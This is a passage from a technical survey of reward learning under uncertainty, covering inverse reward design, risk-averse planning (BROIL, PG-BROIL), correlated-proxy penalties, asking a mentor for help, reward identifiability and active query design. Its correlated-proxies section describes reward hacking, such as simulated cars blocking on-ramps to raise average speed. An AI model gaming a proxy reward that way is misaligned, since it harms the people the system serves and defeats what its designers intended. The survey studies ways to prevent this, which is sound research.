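In a preliminary comparison of planners, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the posterior samples were poor. Suppose each step scores −1 and the robot has two samples, one with lava at −3 and ice at +3, the other with the signs reversed. A 4-step route crosses one cell of each, and a detour around them takes 8 steps. Over the whole trajectory, lava and ice cancel under both samples, so the route's worst case is −4 and the robot takes it. If the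 robot instead takes the minimum at each cell, both terrains count as −3, so the route scores −10 and the robot takes the detour, which scores −8.

The per-trajectory version would need a single sample that penalises both terrains. With ten unfamiliar terrains, each independently bad in half of the posterior, only one sample in 1,024 penalises all ten. A set of 20 samples has a 2 per cent chance of containing such a sample, but for every terrain it almost certainly contains at least one sample that penalises that terrain. The per-step minimum can also be too pessimistic, because it combines weights that don't appear together in any candidate. Even if the robot knew that exactly one of lava and ice was harmful, it would treat both as harmful.

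Both versions use the posterior probabilities only to decide which candidates get into the sample. A candidate with probability 0.05 has a 40 per cent chance of appearing among ten samples and a 99 per cent chance among a hundred. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when it has more computing power, even if its beliefs stay the same.

### What counts as zero?

Adding a constant vector to every trajectory's feature counts doesn't affect the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case, because the shift changes the reward by a different amount under each candidate reward function. For example, if the robot measures feature counts relative to the route over the lava, that route scores 0 under every candidate. The detour scores −2 if lava is harmless and +1 if it is harmful. Its worst case is therefore −2, so the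 robot that plans for the worst case crosses the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference reward $c_i$ from each candidate's evaluation, and compare three choices:

- The first assigns zero features to the starting state, which encourages the robot to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely.
- The second uses the feature counts $\tilde\phi$ that the proxy produced in training, so that $c_i = w_i^\top\tilde\phi$. An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have done in training.
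- The third sets $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$. A trajectory's score is then the log probability that a noisily rational person with weights $w_i$ would choose it, so it reflects how the trajectory compares with the alternatives.

Applied to the two routes in the example, with the proxy's training route taking 6 steps and crossing no grass or lava, these give:

| Reference | Worst case over the lava | Worst case of the detour | Choice |
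|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −7 | −6 | Detour |
| Training feature counts | −1 | 0 | Detour |
| Log normalising constant | −1.31 | −2.13 | Lava |

The third reference favours crossing the lava because crossing is at most 1 worse than the best route, while the detour can be 2 worse. If the harmful candidate gave lava a weight of −30, this reference would favour the detour too. So an instruction to plan for the worst case must also specify the reference. Training feature counts worked best as the reference in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

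### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward is for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. They generated random maps in which neighbouring cells tend to match. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps added 5 per cent lava and kept dirt and grass in the same proportion, at 66.5 and 28.5 per cent.

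Two conditions gave the robot convenient features and a randomly chosen proxy:

- *Side effects.* The robot had a separate indicator for each of the four terrains. No lava appeared in training.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot had two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. They agreed throughout training. In the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. A proxy that relied on the fooled sensor would send a literal robot to the lava. An inverse reward design (IRD) robot considers it equally likely that the designer meant the other sensor, so in the worst case only a cell that both sensors identify as a target is worth visiting.

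The other two conditions were harder because no feature indicated lava. Instead, each terrain produced random 50-dimensional readings with their own mean and spread. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings from the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as one of those terrains and gave each label the designer's reward for that terrain.

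*Inverse Reward Design* compared a literal robot with IRD robots that approximated the normalising constant using either sampled proxies or imaginary demonstrations. It measured the share of test runs in which each robot touched lava, and reported the results only in bar charts. The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal one in both of the simpler conditions, and the raw-observation condition gave much the same pattern. All the methods did worse with the classifier, because it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The IRD robot reasoned about cells that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder for the robot to discover what it was unsure of.

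The raw-observation result is the most impressive, because the robot avoided a danger that neither it nor the designer had a name for. But the measure is one-sided, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from inferring the posterior and how much from worst-case planning, because it didn't include a robot that inferred the posterior but planned with its average.

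The main drawback of the method is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If gold never appeared in training, some sampled rewards will penalise it, and the robot will stay away for the same reason that it avoids lava. Most unfamiliar things in a real building, such as a new carpet, are neither very valuable nor dangerous, and a robot that avoids them all is not much use.

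### Trading the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner need not worry much about a strange floor pattern. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted combination of the average and the bad outcomes:

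$$\max_\pi\;\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

Here $\psi(\pi,R)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does if the true reward is $R$. The *conditional value at risk*, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior, or the worst tenth when $\alpha = 0.9$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the average-reward robot, and $\lambda = 0$ gives one that considers only the tail.

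In the lava example with $\alpha = 0.9$, the harmful candidate accounts for all of the worst tenth for the lava route, so the route's CVaR is −7. Its combined score is $-7 + 1.6\lambda$, against −6 for the detour, and the robot crosses if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. Unlike a plain worst case, CVaR depends on the probabilities. If the harmful candidate had probability 0.01, a robot that planned for the worst case would still detour whenever its sample included that candidate. But the CVaR of crossing would rise to −4.3, so a BROIL robot would cross even at $\lambda = 0$.

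For known environments with a finite number of states, Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program. They report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In one test, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacing them is expensive, while neglecting them is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy never replaces anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. The intermediate policies give up a little expected reward to do much better in the worst cases.

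Another of their tests shows that the reference point still matters. A demonstrator crosses a grid using only white cells. The robot must plan from a corner the demonstration didn't cover, where the shortest route crosses red cells. With $\lambda = 0$ and absolute reward as $\psi$, the robot crosses a red cell under the most cautious setting. Some candidate rewards penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a shorter trip limits the possible loss. When $\psi$ is instead the difference between the robot's reward and the demonstrator's, the robot avoids red cells entirely under the same setting.

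*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous motion and unknown dynamics. The extended method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward, and finds which rewards make up the tail. It then improves the policy with extra weight on those rewards. Scoring the same trajectories under many rewards takes computation but no further experience.

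In one task, a robot can cut through a grey region whose effect on reward is +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with 0.3, 0 with 0.2, −40 with 0.05 and −500 with 0.05. The average effect is +5, so the robot drives straight through at high $\lambda$, but it avoids the region almost entirely at low $\lambda$. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, which would make −500 a bonus, but the intended sign is clear from the accompanying text.) At $\lambda = 0$, training became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ both on average and in the tail.

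Javed and colleagues also compared using the same posterior with and without risk aversion, which the Lavaland experiments had not done. The posterior came from Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations.

| Task and measure | Single best-fitting reward | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter robot: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Litter robot: steps in the forbidden border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
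| Robot arm: steps on the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in an unfamiliar region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The arm task resembles Lavaland, because no demonstration entered the unfamiliar region and the posterior for its weight ran from −1 to +1. The average weight was positive, so the average-reward robot often went in. The litter result is more surprising, because the cautious robot also got more done. The average reward gave about as much credit for standing in the white area as for picking up litter, so a robot could earn reward by just standing there. Many candidate rewards penalised this, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too.

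These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works. The litter result is for the best $\lambda$ tried, 0.8, whereas the arm experiment used 0.15, and Javed and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance. The arm results also varied widely between episodes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL protects only against rewards that the posterior includes.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

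In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a designer's *base policy* rather than a posterior. They assume that this policy behaves acceptably, as a model of ordinary human driving would, and that the proxy has a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions the policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy optimised for speed makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone else waits.

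Their theorem bounds the change in true reward $R$ from what the designer can measure about the proxy $\tilde R$:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $G$ is how much more true reward the new policy earns than the base policy, and $\tilde G$ is the same difference for the proxy reward. Each is divided by the standard deviation of its reward under the base policy. The divergence $\chi^2 = \sum \mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ compares the two policies' *occupancies*, the shares of time $\mu(s,a)$ they spend on each state and action.

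Suppose the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time on rough ground, the new policy spends 10 per cent, and nothing else changes. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.82. With $r = 0.6$, the proxy must improve by more than 0.72 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If the base policy spent only 0.1 per cent of its time on rough ground, the requirement would rise to 2.5 standard deviations. If it never went there, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

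Developers of language models already use a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss a slow drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They compared the penalties in five environments, and the table gives the median true reward in each.

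| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
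| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy, while adding the occupancy penalty did better than the base policy. However, the table's results for each method use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer couldn't measure. In the pandemic simulation, most of the possible improvement lay too far from the base policy to reach. This is the pot-of-gold problem again, because a robot that stays near familiar behaviour will not find good things which that behaviour never reached.

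*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* brings back the worst case. For each policy, it finds the least favourable reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. After scaling the proxy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

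This policy had better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, since it optimises worst-case reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, it also had higher and steadier reward over 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. A variant that allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features is less pessimistic, but it lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from its list. Nobody has a principled way to choose $r$, and the experiments used values from 0.3 to 0.9.

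### Stopping to ask

A robot that plans with the average reward can ignore its uncertainty only if it will learn nothing more before it acts. Suppose the robot in the lava example can first ask the designer whether lava is harmful. It would detour after a yes and cross after a no, for an average reward of −4.9 instead of −5.4. Asking is therefore worth up to about half a step, even to a robot that is indifferent to risk. A robot that was certain of a lava weight of −1.4 would have no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key use of the posterior, and several methods exist for choosing which questions to ask.

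Some problems have no safe solution without help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that has tried neither can't tell which is which. When their agent reaches a state unlike those it has seen before, it asks a mentor, who shows what he would do there. They prove that the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent.

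The proof assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper from 2024, uses the same assumption to avoid computing a posterior, since the agent only has to measure distances between situations. But a posterior lets a robot skip the question when the same action is best under every candidate reward. The guarantee also takes effect slowly. The bound on total lost reward grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

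The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor policy when its estimate of future reward falls below a threshold. It also follows a mentor at random intervals, less often as time passes, to discover good strategies it would otherwise neglect.

If no mentor is available, the robot may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) assumes that abstaining always earns exactly 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. This assumption fixes the reference point and suits a system that can turn down a task. A car at motorway speed cannot safely abstain, because stopping there is itself dangerous.

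## How many situations does it take to pin down a reward?

Caution limits the harm an uncertain robot can do, but evidence from more environments can reduce the uncertainty. The number of environments needed depends on whether the person's choices show only which option she prefers or also how strongly she prefers it. Some uncertainty remains no matter how many environments are used.

### What one environment leaves open

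Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that more environments can remove from ambiguity that no environment can. They illustrate the first kind with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a cell *x* in a maze. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or a cell *y* that lies on some of the shortest paths has a small reward too. A maze with different walls can show that *y* has value. Another maze can show how much value *y* has, if the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11.

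The second kind includes the overall scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh compare to a choice of units. It also includes a constant added to the reward of every state, which the agent receives whatever it does. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in any environment, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the agent's true reward is not constant.

The added constant is harmless only if the agent collects rewards for the same length of time whatever it does. That holds in Amin and Singh's model, where the agent never stops. It doesn't hold in the park examples, where the route ends when the robot arrives. Adding 1 to the reward for every step there would cancel the step weight of −1, so the robot would no longer be penalized for taking a longer route.

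### When the person always chooses the best option

A perfectly rational person's choice between two routes shows which one she prefers but not by how much. Suppose we know only that she considers crossing one lava cell as bad as walking somewhere between 0 and 32 extra steps. In the first environment, she can cross one lava cell or take a detour of 16 extra steps. If she takes the detour, the next environment's detour is 24 extra steps, and if she crosses the lava, it is 8. Five environments narrow the range to a width of one step, and each further halving takes one more environment.

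Amin and Singh run this kind of search on every state at once. Their learner can choose any transition probabilities among $d$ fixed states. It first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state or the best. Its choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble, and the learner adjusts the gamble's odds for the next environment.

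The total number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error on a scale from the worst state to the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. But this relies on environments where an action can lead at random to either of two distant corners, which no real maze allows. Amin and Singh therefore also tested a learner that could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell was above 5. After 25 random mazes it was still 0.97, about the same as missing one of the small rewards entirely. Choosing each maze for the information it was expected to give reduced the error to 0.27.

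A learner can also vary the task's reward instead of the environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person has a fixed, unknown reward for things such as courtesy to other drivers, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. The known reward fixes the scale, so only the constant remains ambiguous. If the learner can set the task rewards, about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations are enough, regardless of the number of states. In their construction, the person can either stay in each state or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner raises or lowers the task reward for staying until it finds the value at which she switches between staying and leaving.

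This doesn't work in every environment. If every route across a park passes through exactly one gate, no payment will reveal how she feels about gates, because all her routes have the same number of them.

When the learner has no control over the tasks, it may never identify the reward, since the same task could come up forever. It would then have no need to, because it could copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the robot's policy loses more than $\epsilon$ compared with the person's best one. She gives a demonstration after each mistake. The robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre, so the ellipsoid shrinks. The number of mistakes is at most

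$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. (The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and the sizes of the feature counts must add up to at most 1.) With four features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this allows 175 mistakes. The bound covers the most unhelpful sequence of tasks possible, so a robot would usually make fewer. But the same paper proves that in the worst case any method makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

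### When the person's choices are noisy

Noise in a person's choices can make her reward easier to pin down. If a noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ takes the better of two routes with probability 0.88, that route must be worth about 2 more to her, since $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. A perfectly rational person would always take the better route, whether the difference was 2 or 200, so we couldn't infer the size of the difference from her choices between the two.

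Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who chooses each action noisily, with a known amount of noise $\lambda$ that plays the role of $1/\beta$. They assume that the learner knows her exact choice probabilities in every state. One environment is still not enough. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state. For any function $v$ that assigns a long-run value to each state, exactly one reward explains the person's policy $\pi$:

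$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The learner cannot separate how much she likes an action from how much she likes the state it leads to.

Suppose she chooses between two paths, each of which leads to a bench where she sits forever. Let the first path be worth $p$ more than the second, and its bench $b$ more per time step. If her discount factor is 0.9, her time on the bench counts as $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ steps. She takes the first path with probability 0.88, so $p + 9b = 2$. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Suppose someone else with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5 takes the first path with probability 0.60. This second person's time on the bench counts as one step, so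 $p + b = 0.4$. The two equations give $p = b = 0.2$.

They still don't show how pleasant the paths are compared with the benches, because the person walks exactly one path, once, whatever she chooses. Cao and colleagues make this point about any starting state that a person leaves immediately and never returns to. A learner also can't find out anything about states the person cannot reach from where she starts.

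Two environments with different dynamics can do the same job as two discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that two are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*, which means roughly that no change to the reward, other than a constant, could go unnoticed in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run:

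$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

Each $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The combined matrix has $2n$ columns, one for the unknown value of each state in each environment, and its rank is one less than that because of the constant. If the rank is any lower, even perfect knowledge of both policies leaves more than the constant undetermined, and the extra ambiguity may be harmful. The condition held in all 100 of Rolland and colleagues' tests with randomly generated dynamics, and for two grids that differed only in how often a move went astray, 40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other.

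Even with only two environments, the learner needs many observations in each to estimate the choice probabilities. In the bench example, estimating them from 100 choices at each discount factor gives $b$ a standard error of about 0.05. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the standard error would be about 0.46, more than twice the true value of $b$, although the equations would still have a unique solution. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can ruin the result if the two environments are too similar. The learner must also know $\lambda$, since otherwise the scale becomes ambiguous again.

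### Enough to act in a new environment

Even with unlimited data, a learner can't recover some parts of a reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner can't identify an unrestricted reward, however many experts it observes, if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A person's actions don't affect how often it rains, so her choices can't show how much she dislikes rain in itself.

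A robot can do without that number for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned from two environments are certain to give an optimal policy in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward was impossible to identify, but any reward that fitted the behaviour of four experts, who had faced different winds, also gave the right policy under new winds. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow.

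Restricting the form of the reward can help more than adding environments. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random, the rank was 552, and adding environments could not have raised it to the 799 required for identification. But once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments identified the weights exactly. This is a strong argument for linear rewards, provided the designer has chosen the right features.

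These results assume that the learner knows each expert's full policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an algorithm with guarantees for learning from demonstrations. It also shows that two experts are enough for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics if the experts' own dynamics differ enough, and that one expert can be enough for small, local changes.

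All of these guarantees cover changes in what actions do, among states the learner already has evidence about, so they don't help a robot that encounters lava for the first time.

### One proxy for each environment

In the three-candidate example, the first proxy left the robot undecided about lava. The designer can provide the missing evidence by adding a training environment that contains lava. Suppose this second environment offers a 4-step route over one lava cell and a 6-step detour. Half of the possible proxies lead the robot over the lava and half lead it along the detour. The designer writes one that leads it along the detour.

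| Candidate | Probability after the first proxy | Chance of writing a proxy that detours | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds grass only | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Minds grass and lava | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Minds neither | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The result is the same as when she compared two such routes directly. The average lava weight falls from −1.4 to −2.5, so even a robot that maximises expected reward now takes the detour.

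She does not need a single proxy that works in both environments. In Ratner and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method, the designer writes a separate proxy $\tilde w_i$ for each training environment $\tilde E_i$, and the robot combines them:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde E_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde E_i).$$

Each factor is the observation model from inverse reward design and has its own normalising constant, which the method estimates from sampled proxies. The method then uses the Metropolis algorithm to draw candidate rewards from the posterior, and the robot plans with their average.

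Averaging the proxies can fail, though it would be simpler. Suppose the first proxy gives steps −1, grass −2 and lava 0, and the second gives steps −1, grass 0 and lava −3. Their average gives lava −1.5, so the robot would cross it in the second environment, where the designer had steered the robot around the lava. The two zeros don't affect the product of likelihoods, because they had no effect on behaviour.

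The product treats each proxy as independent evidence, which is wrong if the designer leaves the sliders where they were when she moves to the next environment.

### Why separate proxies are easier to write

Ratner and colleagues explain the advantage with *feasible reward sets*. An environment's feasible set contains every reward that makes the robot follow the desired trajectory there, within some tolerance. With the step weight fixed at −1, the first environment in the example requires a grass weight below −1 and allows any lava weight. The second requires a lava weight below −2 and allows any grass weight. If grass can range from 0 to −2 and lava from 0 to −4, half of the proxies work in each environment but only a quarter work in both. With ten environments that each test a different feature in this way, half of the proxies would still work in each environment, but only one in 1,024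 would work in all ten.

Ratner and colleagues tested how well people choose reward weights, since people do not pick them at random. Participants recruited online adjusted sliders until a robot behaved as required, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a joint reward for all of them. In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid worlds with different terrains. In the second, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The researchers then measured regret in environments that the participants had not seen.

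Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. Participants also found it much easier. In the grid worlds they always used the separate method first, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the joint method. Part of the improvement in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference, which isn't normally applied to joint rewards. Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the joint rewards, and separate design still led to significantly lower regret in both studies.

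They had picked the five grid worlds so that none contained every terrain, which favours separate design. Three further studies in grid worlds, with 80 people each, varied the conditions:

- *Feasible sets.* People spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets. Separate design reduced regret significantly when the sets were large, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when they were small. Small sets were harder to design for but led to lower regret overall, because few wrong rewards produce the right behaviour in them.
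- *Features per environment.* Separate design tended to do better when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. The methods were about equal with two terrains, where the trade-off is trivial, and with five, where the designer has to set every weight each time anyway.
- *Number of environments.* With between three and nine environments, separate design had lower regret overall and people found it easier. It saved a significant amount of time only with five. Each additional environment needs its own proxy, so the work keeps growing.

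On average across these studies, separate design reduced the time by 25.7 per cent and the regret by 43.6 per cent. These figures are probably a better guide to what a designer can expect than those from the main studies.

Even so, the participants had an easier job than a real designer. Ratner and colleagues showed them the trajectory that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it, so they never had to decide what the robot should do. This gave everyone the same goal and let the researchers calculate regret. The target trajectories in all the environments also came from one reward, so the separate proxies were all evidence about that reward. A designer using her own judgement might want a wide berth around the vase in one room and accept a narrow one in the next, for reasons that none of the features capture. Multiplying the likelihoods would then give the robot a compromise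 between the two, possibly with high confidence.

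## Which questions and test situations should the designer be shown?

Each extra proxy takes the designer time to write, so a robot should help her spend that time well. It can do this by using the posterior to predict how she would answer a question or write a proxy, and therefore how much it would learn from her.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in units of bits. It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1 when two candidates are equally likely. In the three-candidate example, the robot's posterior after the first proxy (0.47, 0.47 and 0.06) has an entropy of 1.28 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the average drop in this entropy once the robot hears the answer $a$. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

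$$\text{IG} = H[a] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[a \mid w]\big].$$

$H[a]$ measures how unsure the robot is about her answer. The subtracted term measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew her true reward, since she sometimes chooses carelessly. The table applies the formula to three questions the robot could ask next, with $\beta = 1$.

| Which route do you prefer? | Uncertainty about her answer | Part due to carelessness | Information gain |
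|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two 6-step routes without grass or lava | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 steps with 2 grass cells, or 6 steps with none | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 4 steps with 1 lava cell, or 6 steps with none | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

If the robot asked the question whose answer it found hardest to predict, it would ask about the two plain routes, because the designer is equally likely to choose either one. It would ask about lava instead if it chose the question with the highest expected information gain.

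The gain is an average, so a particular answer can leave the robot less certain. If the designer preferred the route over the grass, contradicting her proxy, all three candidates would become equally probable and the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead judges a piece of feedback by its worst-case gain.

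### Asking about second-best behaviour

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues describe Alice, who is writing a reward for software that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). The flights below fit this example.

| Price | Stops | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | 14 |
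| $7 | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 13 |

Alice's first proxy counts only the price, so the software buys the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the software switches to the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about red-eyes because the software never wrongly chose one. With a different set of flights, it buys a cheap red-eye when she would have paid more to fly by day.

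Ordinary inverse reward design would not solve this. Her proxy is evidence that the $7 flight is the best of the three, but if she would pay up to $5 to avoid a stop, that flight is the best whether she would pay nothing or almost $6 to avoid a night flight.

The robot can learn more by limiting Alice's options. Suppose it offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. With the first, which counts only the price, the robot would buy the $6 flight. With the second, which also penalises red-eyes, it would buy the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, and by choosing the second reward she reveals that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

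A choice of the single best behaviour out of ten has ten possible outcomes. Pairwise questions can reveal a full ranking, and ten behaviours have about 3.6 million rankings. (A linear reward may rule out many of these.)

### Active inverse reward design

Mindermann and colleagues give the designer a series of small reward design problems. After each answer, the robot updates its posterior using the observation model from inverse reward design, then chooses the next question based on expected information gain.

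A *discrete query* offers the designer a few complete proxies. There are about 75 million ways to choose five proxies from a pool of 100, so the algorithm builds the set greedily, each time adding the proxy that most increases the information gain. This takes about 500 evaluations, which all reuse the proxies' stored behaviour. A small random pool is less limiting than its size suggests, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

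Comparing complete proxies can be hard when they differ in many ways. A *feature query* instead lets the designer set one or a few weights while the robot fixes the others. How useful the query is depends heavily on the fixed values. If the robot fixes Alice's penalty for a stop at 5 and lets her adjust the penalty for red-eyes, the software buys the $7 flight at every setting below 6, so she has no reason to prefer one of those settings to another. If it fixes the penalty for a stop at 0, the software switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when she raises the red-eye penalty above 2. The algorithm chooses the free features greedily and adjusts the fixed weights by gradient descent, which took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

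The tests used simulated designers who followed the observation model with $\beta = 0.5$, which the robot knew. In one domain the robot chose among 100 flights with 20 features. In the other it moved around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, which it should approach or avoid. The designer answered 20 queries about a single training environment, and the robot then planned with its average reward in 100 test environments.

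Offering the designer every proxy at once, as ordinary inverse reward design does, gave the lowest regret after the first query. But small random queries did better after as few as five had been asked, once the robot had mostly found the best training behaviour and needed to learn about the other behaviours. Choosing queries for their information gain did much better than choosing them at random, and the greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

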